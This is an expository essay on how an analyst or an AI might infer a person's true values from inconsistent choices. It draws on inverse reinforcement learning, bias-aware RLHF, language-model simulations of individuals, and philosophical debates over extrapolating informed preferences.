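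Under consumer sovereignty, the apple is better for the worker after lunch and the chocolate bar is better for her in the late afternoon. Under normative context-independence, one ranking must hold at both times. The two principles can't both be right, and normative individualism gives no reason to prefer either, because she chooses each snack in some context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that purification needs context-independence, but that this principle is hard to justify for someone whose choices depend on context. They conclude that it "might be impossible" to find a general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices.

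The argument shows that when choices vary with context, an analyst must adopt some principle that the choices don't supply. It doesn't rule out a good inference about a particular person, especially when the analyst has evidence about that person's beliefs or reasons, so it is less sweeping than the word "impossibility" in the subtitle suggests.

In the later article, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare contexts to voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into one ordering can meet all of a few modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. For one person, these conditions require the method to respect any ranking that holds in every context, rank each pair using only the person's choices about that pair, and not let a single context determine the whole ordering. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can meet these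 conditions only by leaving some options unranked. The fewest-contradictions method breaks the condition about pairs, as when the ranking of a and c depended on b. Purification that always favored the mirror over the cafeteria would break the condition against letting a single context determine the ordering.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but a real person may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Someone whose rankings mostly agree across contexts could still have a usable ordering.

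Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, *consumer autonomy*. Under this principle, a choice should count as showing what is better for a person only if they know about the irrelevant features that influenced it. In their example, a voter's choice of candidate depends partly on how often he has seen the candidate on social media, although he doesn't realise this. The analyst thinks that the candidate's visibility should not matter, but that the manipulation used to gain it should. But the voter might regard such tactics as an ordinary part of an election, so the analyst should tell him about the influence and let him judge.

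On this view, a choice is autonomous only if the person knows what influenced it and accepts that influence. The unwilling addict knows what moves him but wishes it didn't, so he fails the second condition. An analyst could test Joe by telling him that he takes whatever is at the front of the counter. If he is annoyed and says he meant to eat fruit, the analyst has grounds for treating the cake as a mistake. If he says that both are fine and he is happy to take whichever is in front, there is no mistake to correct and no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

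## Inferring values from behaviour when the person's errors are unknown

We can correct Fred's request for box A because we know where the diamond is. Often nobody knows which of a person's choices rest on errors, so an analyst has to infer both the errors and the values from what the person does. AI researchers call a closely related task *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse task is to infer the reward function behind someone's behaviour. This requires an assumption about the person's *planner*, the sound or faulty procedure that turns their values into actions.

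### Choosing better options more often

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random slips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at much the same formula for this. For a single choice, the probability of option a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

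where R is the reward and the sum runs over all the available options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always take the best option. With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b)))).

Suppose Nina is on a diet but orders dessert on eight restaurant visits out of ten. Rearranging the formula gives

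β(R(dessert) − R(no dessert)) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

If β is 1, dessert is worth 1.39 more to her than no dessert, and if β is 2, it is worth about 0.69 more. The units are arbitrary, so this difference hardly matters. But the conclusion that she values dessert more depends on the assumption that she makes only random errors. Suppose instead that the sight of the dessert trolley pushes her towards ordering, with a strength of 2, whatever she values. With β at 1,

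R(dessert) − R(no dessert) + 2 ≈ 1.39,

so dessert is worth 0.61 *less* to her than no dessert. Both models predict that she will order it eight times in ten.

The usual assumption can still be good enough in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Even there, more than one reward function will fit the data. If a driver takes a long detour to avoid traffic, an analyst could give the detour itself a high reward. That would explain the trip perfectly but wrongly predict the same detour on a day when the main road was clear. Watching the driver in sufficiently different conditions can distinguish between such reward functions, provided that the assumed planner is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025)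 points out that the standard model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, even if the resulting reward is not the person's own.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about the planner. They gave the observer a great advantage, perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every possible situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if

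p(R) = π,

meaning that the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives. If Nina goes to restaurants, for example, she could care only about collecting stamps, because her planner might ignore stamps and make her go to restaurants.

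Some of the pairs that fit are very simple to construct. Suppose that Nina now orders dessert every time, after promising in the morning that she won't, and says on the way home that she regrets it. Define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

| Planner | Reward function | What Nina values |
|---|---|---|
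| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | R_π | Promising, eating dessert and voicing regret, exactly as she does |
| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −R_π | Anything except what she does |
| Indifferent: produces her behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
| Fallible: plans well in advance but gives in to temptation | Health above sweets | Skipping dessert |

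Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. Most people who knew Nina would pick the fourth, but all four predict the same promises, orders and regrets. Observing her in more situations can't distinguish them, because they make the same predictions in every situation.

A machine trying to serve Nina without knowing which pair was right could do badly whichever plan it chose. Suppose that under some reward function R, the best possible plan is worth M, the worst is worth m, and the machine's plan is worth v. The machine's plan falls short of the best one by M − v if R is correct, and by v − m if −R is correct. These shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of the largest possible loss.

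### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not single out the right planner and reward function. They measure a pair's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Take the simplest pair that fits Nina. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. Therefore

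K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra code. A similar argument covers opposite values. Let −p be a planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If p and R fit Nina, then −p and −R do too, and their complexity differs from the original pair's by at most c. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a Nina who values health from one who values illness and pursues it perversely.

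These results depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that a single character stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as finding the largest number or reversing a sign take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

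This shows only that the false pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. To conclude that simplicity favours them, Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would recognise as right is much more complex. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for wine and for chocolates. It would also have to specify what counts as an error, although people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals sometimes change their minds.

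The conjecture is open to doubt. A true account of Nina would be very complex, but so would any program that reproduced everything she does. If her brain produces her behaviour by pursuing health with limited self-control, describing that process might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The standard mathematical version of the preference for simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra binary digit, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. We reject needlessly complicated versions of physical laws for the same reason.

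However, the shortest description of Nina's brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function, a problem that resembles Infante and colleagues' objection to the inner rational agent. Even if it does divide this way, the same code could describe a system that maximises health or one that minimises ill health. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what Nina will do, but it determines whether a machine acting for her should raise the number or lower it.

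Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why it matters more for values than for physics when two theories make identical predictions. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would be silly but harmless, since engineers could use it to make the same calculations. But two accounts of a person's values that make identical predictions can lead a machine to do very different things for that person. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. A machine might decide that drinking coffee is a mistake and help the person stop, or it might equally decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since the person would seem to want it after trying it.

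### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need *normative assumptions* to choose between such accounts. These assumptions concern which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot establish them by observing behaviour alone. The β formula contains one, that people tend to choose what they value more. We might also assume that lasting regret usually indicates a mistake, or that pain is usually bad for the person who feels it.

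Manipulation is another example. Suppose an advertisement gets someone to buy a product they would never otherwise have considered. The advertisement may have helped them find something they wanted, or the advertiser may have overridden what they wanted. Both explanations can fit everything the person does before and after seeing the advertisement. An analyst who favours the second has assumed that behaviour under manipulation is poor evidence of a person's values.

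The obvious reply is that people make these judgements all the time. Nina's friends think she wants to lose weight and finds dessert hard to resist, not that she wants to be ill, and Nina would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's errors, and infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone.

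Many of these shared assumptions are probably correct, because people have similar bodies and brains. Someone who knows how hunger and embarrassment feel has a good starting point for understanding Nina. The theorem gives her friends no new reason for doubt, since they never relied on behaviour alone. But their agreement helps less with disputes such as the one between Savage and Allais, where people disagree about whether there was an error.

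A machine can also learn from human writing what people usually call a mistake. Its designer would still have to assume that these judgements are a good guide to people's values, but that assumption is much shorter to write down than a complete list of human errors. This may be the most practical way to meet the theorem's requirement, though the machine would inherit whatever mistakes people share.

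Nina's promises and expressions of regret are part of her behaviour, so the degenerate pairs already account for them, even though what she says about herself seems to be better evidence than her orders. On the first pair in the table, she says that she regrets dessert because she values saying so. To reject this, we have to assume that people's statements about their wants are usually sincere and reasonably well informed. Most of us would accept that within limits. One limit is that people can readily explain choices they never made, as the choice blindness experiments showed.

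Knowledge of the brain adds evidence that behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. However, he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. The two aims are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

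That works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in it. Such a rule would itself need normative assumptions, although detailed knowledge of how the brain learns and feels might make them easier to defend.

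### Learning from people with systematic biases

In practice, researchers make an assumption about the planner and try to make it more realistic. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very small errors in the assumed planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In the model of Nina's case with the trolley, for example, an assumed push of 1.3 implies that she slightly favours dessert, while 1.5 implies that she slightly favours skipping it.

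*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a person's irrationality can help an observer infer their rewards if the observer models it correctly. For example, if Nina walks home by a longer route to avoid a bakery, an observer who models temptation can explain the detour as self-control, while one who models only random errors would have to treat it as a slip or a liking for longer walks.

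Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this idea to the feedback that companies use to train language models. Developers usually give every rating the same β, although raters differ in how consistent they are. Horter and colleagues instead have another language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a particular choice, and then set

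β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold for suspicion and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of about 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets about 0.05. The second choice will therefore have little influence on the inferred reward.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke well-known biases, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% for models trained with a fixed β. The method worked well only where the judging model could detect the bias. The improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for four types that it detected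 with less than 55% accuracy.

The experiment required someone to decide beforehand which answers were biased. That is reasonable for questions about probability, where one answer is wrong, but there is no established correct answer to check Nina's choice of dessert against. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which biases can obscure, and they acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism.

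Their method needs a known list of biases, but an observer may not know whether a person is biased at all. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that merely watching someone's choices may never settle this. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a loyal customer remembers half of the bad meals as good. To her, it seems to serve a good meal

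0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

of the time. If she learns from experience in the way their model assumes, she will choose exactly as an unbiased customer would if the restaurant really succeeded 70% of the time. An observer who sees only where each woman eats can't tell them apart, however long the observer watches.

An experiment can sometimes distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. If the observer arranged for a restaurant to serve several bad meals in a row, an unbiased customer would learn to go elsewhere. A customer with confirmation bias, who dismisses bad results more readily the more confident she already is, would keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues proved that this test can identify confirmation bias with as little error as the observer likes, given a suitable starting point and enough failures. But the test can fail to identify a bias that doesn't depend on what the person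 believes, for example if she overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one.

The test also assumes that the observer knows how each type of customer learns. Discovering that the customer misremembers bad meals would not show whether she goes there for the food or because the place is familiar.

A gentler approach is to ask people about things they may have overlooked. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations by people who may attend to some features of a task and neglect others. It then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. The method assumes that the same reward function explains both sets of demonstrations. That assumption seems safe if someone forgot to keep a cup away from a laptop, but it is less safe where people construct their preferences as they answer, because drawing attention to a feature may change how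 much they care about it.

### Simulating a particular person

Language models can predict what a person will say without first inferring a reward function. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions for about two hours, then answered surveys. The researchers gave a language model this material and asked it to answer other survey questions as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

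| How the answer was predicted | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. The simulation was right 72.8% of the time, and people agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time, so the simulation covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between guessing and self-agreement, or about two-thirds. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but that figure includes accuracy that guessing alone would achieve.

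People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark, but it is not a strict ceiling. Suppose someone gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, independently each time. Their answers on two occasions will match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68,

yet someone who always predicted A would be right 80% of the time. A simulation could therefore match a person's answers more often than the person does. Nobody could predict this person's every answer, however, because the variation is partly random. A simulation that always gave answer A would also hide how uncertain the person was.

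The simulations did worse on games played for real money, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the version based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players too often chose whatever earned them the most money, and giving them more personal information didn't correct this.

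Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success simulating people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the simulations' responses had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with people's own. Their average accuracy was 74.8%, barely above the 73.4% that the same language model achieved with no information about the person. These studies covered many unfamiliar topics, while Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from other parts of the same survey and an interview on similar subjects. This probably explains part of the difference in results, and Park and colleagues' use of a newer model may explain some of it too. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error is not enough to show that a simulation captures an individual, since a guess based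 on the general population can come close too.

Simulations also tend to leave out people's errors. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six language models on 16 effects, most of them well-known biases, that the people being simulated had shown. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse in a question about vaccination, but five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

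An analyst can't assume that a simulation like this has the person's values and makes fewer mistakes, because nobody has checked which of the missing responses the person would call mistakes. The language model may have replaced some of the person's considered preferences with its own usual answers, which may be what other people would recommend.

Better models may remove these distortions. A perfect simulation of Nina would promise in the morning to skip dessert, order it in the evening and regret it on the way home. An analyst could question it in a thousand circumstances without tiring or upsetting her. The analyst would then have complete knowledge of her behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that knowledge. If asked what Nina really valued, the simulation would answer as she would, and its answer might depend on whether the dessert trolley was in front of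 her. To decide which answer to act on, the analyst would still have to assume something about when Nina makes mistakes.

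## Extrapolating through knowledge and reflection

Clara is a medical student who can't decide between becoming a surgeon and working part-time to raise a family. Suppose an analyst has found no mistake behind her indecision. She still knows little about either life, and with more knowledge or more time to think, she might come to see one as clearly better.

Learning could remove her conflict, for example if she discovered that surgeons at her hospital can work three days a week. It could also make it worse, if she found that she loves operating just as much as she loves looking after her nephew. Facts are most likely to help when a conflict rests on a false belief. If two things she cares about really compete, she may understand both perfectly and still be torn, as SuperReasoner was over cake and fruit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *On the limits of idealized values*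 (2021), arguing that if knowing some of the facts doesn't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't either.

The LessWrong post *CEV* gives a reason to expect more conflict as extrapolation goes further. People with rival ideologies behave similarly in everyday life but would design very different universes. The post is about agreement between people, but something similar can happen within one person. Someone who believes in both freedom and equality may rarely have to choose between them in daily life, but could hardly design a society without choosing.

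### What the extrapolator has to decide

The analyst must first decide which facts the better-informed Clara would know. Giving her only the relevant facts requires judging which facts are relevant, and that depends partly on what she cares about. Giving her all the facts would turn her into something very unlike Clara. Carlsmith suggests imagining a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose concepts its original self could not understand.

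Complete information would include everything that might change a person's values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He now thinks that reading it would be brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had enlightened him. Anyone extrapolating his values has to decide whether his fully informed self has read the novel.

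How the analyst supplies a fact also matters. In a comment on a LessWrong article co-written by crazy88, Yudkowsky describes a simple procedure in which the analyst separates a person's aims from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with more accurate ones, and sees what the person would then choose. This would work for someone about to drink bleach who mistakes it for water. A reply to *CEV* applies the same idea to a religious fundamentalist. An analyst who simulated telling him that God doesn't exist would probably get an angry argument, so the reply suggests changing what the simulated man expects to happen. But his faith may be both a belief about the world and something he values, in which case the analyst can't replace the belief without affecting the value. Yudkowsky warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy, and that extracting coherent values from it would take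 more than swapping beliefs.

Knowing a fact is different from imagining it vividly. Carlsmith describes Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano although he knows the money could save several lives through a malaria charity. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would donate the money. But he could also picture twenty years of playing the piano, and whichever option the analyst makes more vivid will have an advantage.

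The analyst must then decide how long the imagined person should reflect. Carlsmith considers asking ten copies of himself to think for a thousand years, and wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any limit seems arbitrary if further thought could reveal a mistake. Stopping when the person's views stop changing seems less arbitrary, but their views may never settle, or may settle in a place that depends on which argument they heard first.

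### Two arguments in two orders

Let w be the weight Clara gives to her career, where 0 means that only family matters and 1 means that only her career does. She starts at 0.5. One argument favours the career and moves her halfway to 1, and the other favours family and moves her halfway to 0:

after the career argument, w becomes (w + 1)/2

after the family argument, w becomes w/2

If she hears the career argument first, her weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she hears the family argument first, it goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The arguments are the same in both cases, but she ends up favoring whichever side she heard last.

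Going over them again doesn't help. If w is her weight just after the family argument, hearing both again, career first, gives

((w + 1)/2)/2 = (w + 1)/4,

which equals w only when w is one third. However she starts, endless repetition leaves her swinging between one third after the family argument and two thirds after the career argument. An analyst could get either answer by choosing when to stop.

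Her weight would settle if she averaged each argument with everything she had considered before. The first argument would then move her half the way toward the position it supports, the second a third, the third a quarter, and so on. After hearing one argument for career and one for family, she would end at 0.5 in either order, passing through 0.75 if the career argument came first and 0.25 if the family argument did.

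Taking smaller steps isn't enough by itself. Suppose Clara becomes harder to persuade, so that the first argument moves her half of the way, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Her view will settle, but where it settles will depend on which argument she heard first.

| How far successive arguments move her | Career, then family | Family, then career | If the arguments keep alternating |
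|---|---|---|---|
| Always half of the way | 0.375 | 0.625 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | Settles near 0.58 if career came first, 0.42 if family did |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 0.5 | 0.5 | Settles at 0.5 |

Even the averaging rule can mislead if Clara counts repetitions as new arguments. If she heard the career argument twice as often as the other, her weight would approach two thirds. If she counted each argument only once, her final weight would depend on which arguments she had heard, not on their order or how often she heard them.

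Of the three rules, only the averaging rule meets Railton's condition that the order of small changes in belief makes no difference in the end. The analyst therefore needs to check both that the answer is stable and that different orders lead to it before concluding that the extrapolation has found something definite about Clara.

### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Philosophers are a good group for testing whether training and reflection protect people from order effects, since many have spent years thinking about the problems that experimenters use. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person read two stories about a runaway boxcar heading towards five people. In one, flipping a switch diverts it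 onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to put someone in its path, either by pushing a hiker off a footbridge or pulling a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

Flipping the switch got an average rating of 3.2 when people read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second. Ratings of the other acts changed less. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seemed to judge flipping the switch more harshly to be consistent. As a result, 45% rated pushing and switching the same when pushing came first, compared with 24% when switching came first. For the trapdoor, the figures were 70% and 46%. The order therefore affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts.

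Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 56% rated the two acts the same when the switch came second, and 26% when it came first. The difference was smaller among the other philosophers (52% and 42%), but this gap between the groups could be due to chance. Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the problems, claimed expertise in them, or said they already had a stable opinion.

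The same people also answered questions like the one about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the question described how many would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case. This group had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and took about twice as long as the others. Reflection affected their judgements, since 39% rated the two boxcar acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't reduce the effect of order or wording.

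A minute or two of solitary thought is far less than an extrapolator would imagine for Clara. Participants also rated each case only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have revised their first answer after reading the second story. Some may have learned something from the hiker case that they would have applied to the switch case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising and still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist these effects.

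The evidence about general principles is more mixed. In an earlier study, the two researchers found that order also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The share who accepted it was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the 2015 study the shares were 59% and 62%, which are not clearly different.

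In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann report that later studies confirmed the order effects among philosophers. They also tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases too, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

Benjamin and colleagues' students resolved many of their conflicting choices once they saw them side by side, whereas the philosophers never saw how they would have answered in the other order. Reflection may therefore help more when people can see their inconsistency than when they are only told to think carefully. An extrapolator could simulate Clara's reflection in both orders and then let each version of her examine the other's conclusion. If the two versions still disagreed, the order would have affected their conclusions even after they knew about its influence.

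### Can one person compare very different lives?

Some facts are hard to learn from a description. Clara may need to raise a child to know what raising one would be like for her. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel used this point against theories that define a person's good as what they would want, or advise themselves to want, if fully informed.

The article co-written by crazy88 sets out Sobel's argument that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can prevent them from experiencing another without bias. After thirty years as a surgeon, for example, Clara might experience family life as someone who missed the operating theatre. To avoid this, she would have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But once she remembered everything, she would have a new outlook, formed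 by all the lives together. She might remember being devoted to surgery but be unable to feel why it had mattered so much, and so misjudge that life.

Sobel also worried that this process might drive the person insane. Even if it didn't, someone who had experienced near-perfection might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, because ordinary life seemed so limited by comparison. If Clara's outlook changes with age, her informed self at 30 may give different advice from her informed self at 60. Choosing one would be arbitrary, and combining their advice would require a rule for weighing one set of wants against the other.

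The article argues that extrapolation doesn't have to meet Sobel's standard. A theory that defines a person's good by their informed wants must give a plausible answer in every case, but an AI that uses those wants as evidence can tolerate some errors. The article suggests simulating versions of the person who develop along different paths, then letting them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live several lives and forget them, but each would know only one life from the inside and might misjudge the others. Someone would also have to choose the voters, since a random selection would let insane versions decide if most paths led to insanity.

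Many comparisons are also easier than Clara's. She doesn't have to live a life of constant pain to know it would be worse than either of her plans. Sobel's argument is strongest when both lives are attractive in ways that only the person living them can fully appreciate, and those are also the cases in which Clara most needs help.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that no neutral judge is needed, because how good a life is for you depends on how you feel while leading it, not on how you would feel about it if you never led it. On this view, the analyst should ask the surgeon about surgery and the mother about family life. But if both are happy, the analyst will need a common scale to decide which life is better.

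Sobel still gives weight to informed preferences, and in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) he defends their use against an objection from the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch argues that if a person's wants determine what is good for them, there is no reason to improve those wants first. He compares this to replacing a watch's batteries, which we do because we want the watch to show the correct time. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, we would have no such reason to replace them. Sobel replies that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but could still benefit from eating it.

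He compares the process to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the taster cleans their palate between samples and varies the order of the flavours. The comparison works well for choices that don't change a person's tastes, but less well for Clara, because thirty years of surgery could change what she enjoys and cares about.

### Is the informed self still the person?

Connie Rosati took up this difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), in a review, also uses ice cream to explain it. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change your tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she might have no independent personality from which to prefer either.

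Rosati also doubted that such an adviser would have authority over the actual person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her informed self would need to empathise with them, and might then want her to be more tactful. If the woman lacks empathy, she may see no reason to care what this other self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of her would want it.

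Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to a self who knows everything about her options. They might not apply to a self who knew everything the woman was capable of knowing. This adviser would be closer to the actual woman, but might not know facts that the woman could understand only by becoming more empathetic.

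Sarch (2011) rejects the assumption behind the argument about authority, which is that something can be good in itself for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for such views and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, tact could be good for the woman even if she could never care about it. This would help a theory of what is good for her more than an attempt to extrapolate her values, since it would be odd to attribute to her a value she couldn't hold.

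There is a better reply if the woman already wishes she were kinder. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are among their present motivations. The woman's wish to be kinder would then give her a reason of her own to listen to the empathetic adviser. Rosati made a related concession, that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek advice. Shemmer (2011) quotes this concession in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*.

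### What the informed self would want for its present self

Railton's theory avoids some of these problems by distinguishing what an informed self wants for itself from what it would want its uninformed self to want. Someone who wants to see a film, for instance, has a reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed self would already know the time and have no wish to look it up, but it would still want its uninformed self to do so.

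The distinction also helps when the informed self has new tastes. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self may want to spend every evening on a difficult problem while recognising that the labourer would get nothing from doing the same.

Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't explain how the informed self should make this adjustment. That self might want leisure for itself and hard work for the labourer simply because it enjoyed watching him struggle. Requiring it to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory uses the informed self to explain what is good for the labourer.

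Shemmer gives another example in which an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require, and wants the present self to convert too. He suggests that an informed self should give only advice that it could, at least in principle, justify to someone the present self has good reason to trust. Lonnie-Plus's advice about clear fluids passes this test, since a doctor could explain it to Lonnie. The convert's advice may fail, because the present self could know all the same facts and reasonably stay unconverted. Shemmer thinks even the most workable version of Railton's theory doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being. The test can still help an analyst separate advice based on better information from advice based on a change of values.

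### When knowledge replaces a value

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another LessWrong post, argues that this separation often fails. A hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief might, with a different upbringing, have been a vegetarian mathematician. The post argues that each set of values is what he wants in those circumstances, and that neither is what he "really" wants. Learning can also remove a desire. People lose interest in watching a film once they know what happens, and someone who can buy meat in a supermarket may no longer value hunting. A prediction of what the hunter would want after years of education may therefore describe the effects of the education rather than the values he had before it.

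A commenter replies to the film example with Railton's distinction. People who don't want to see a film again can still recommend it to someone who hasn't. The distinction works well for the film but less well for the hunter, because the mathematician's advice might depend on the values his education gave him.

Another reply is that many of these changes affect only the means to a goal. The hunter may want food and status, and the mathematician may want status too. If the hunter values hunting only because it feeds his family, a supermarket could replace it without taking away anything he values for its own sake. But if he loves the hunt itself, losing interest in it would be a loss, even if he no longer noticed the loss.

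The post also describes someone who is inclined to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. After studying game theory, he decides to betray. The post's question is whether the theory has helped him achieve his goal or deleted one of his goals. A commenter answers that if he cares about the other player, he can learn all of game theory and still cooperate. He should change his mind only if he learns a better way to get what he already wants. But he might also misunderstand the theory and conclude that caring about the other player is irrational.

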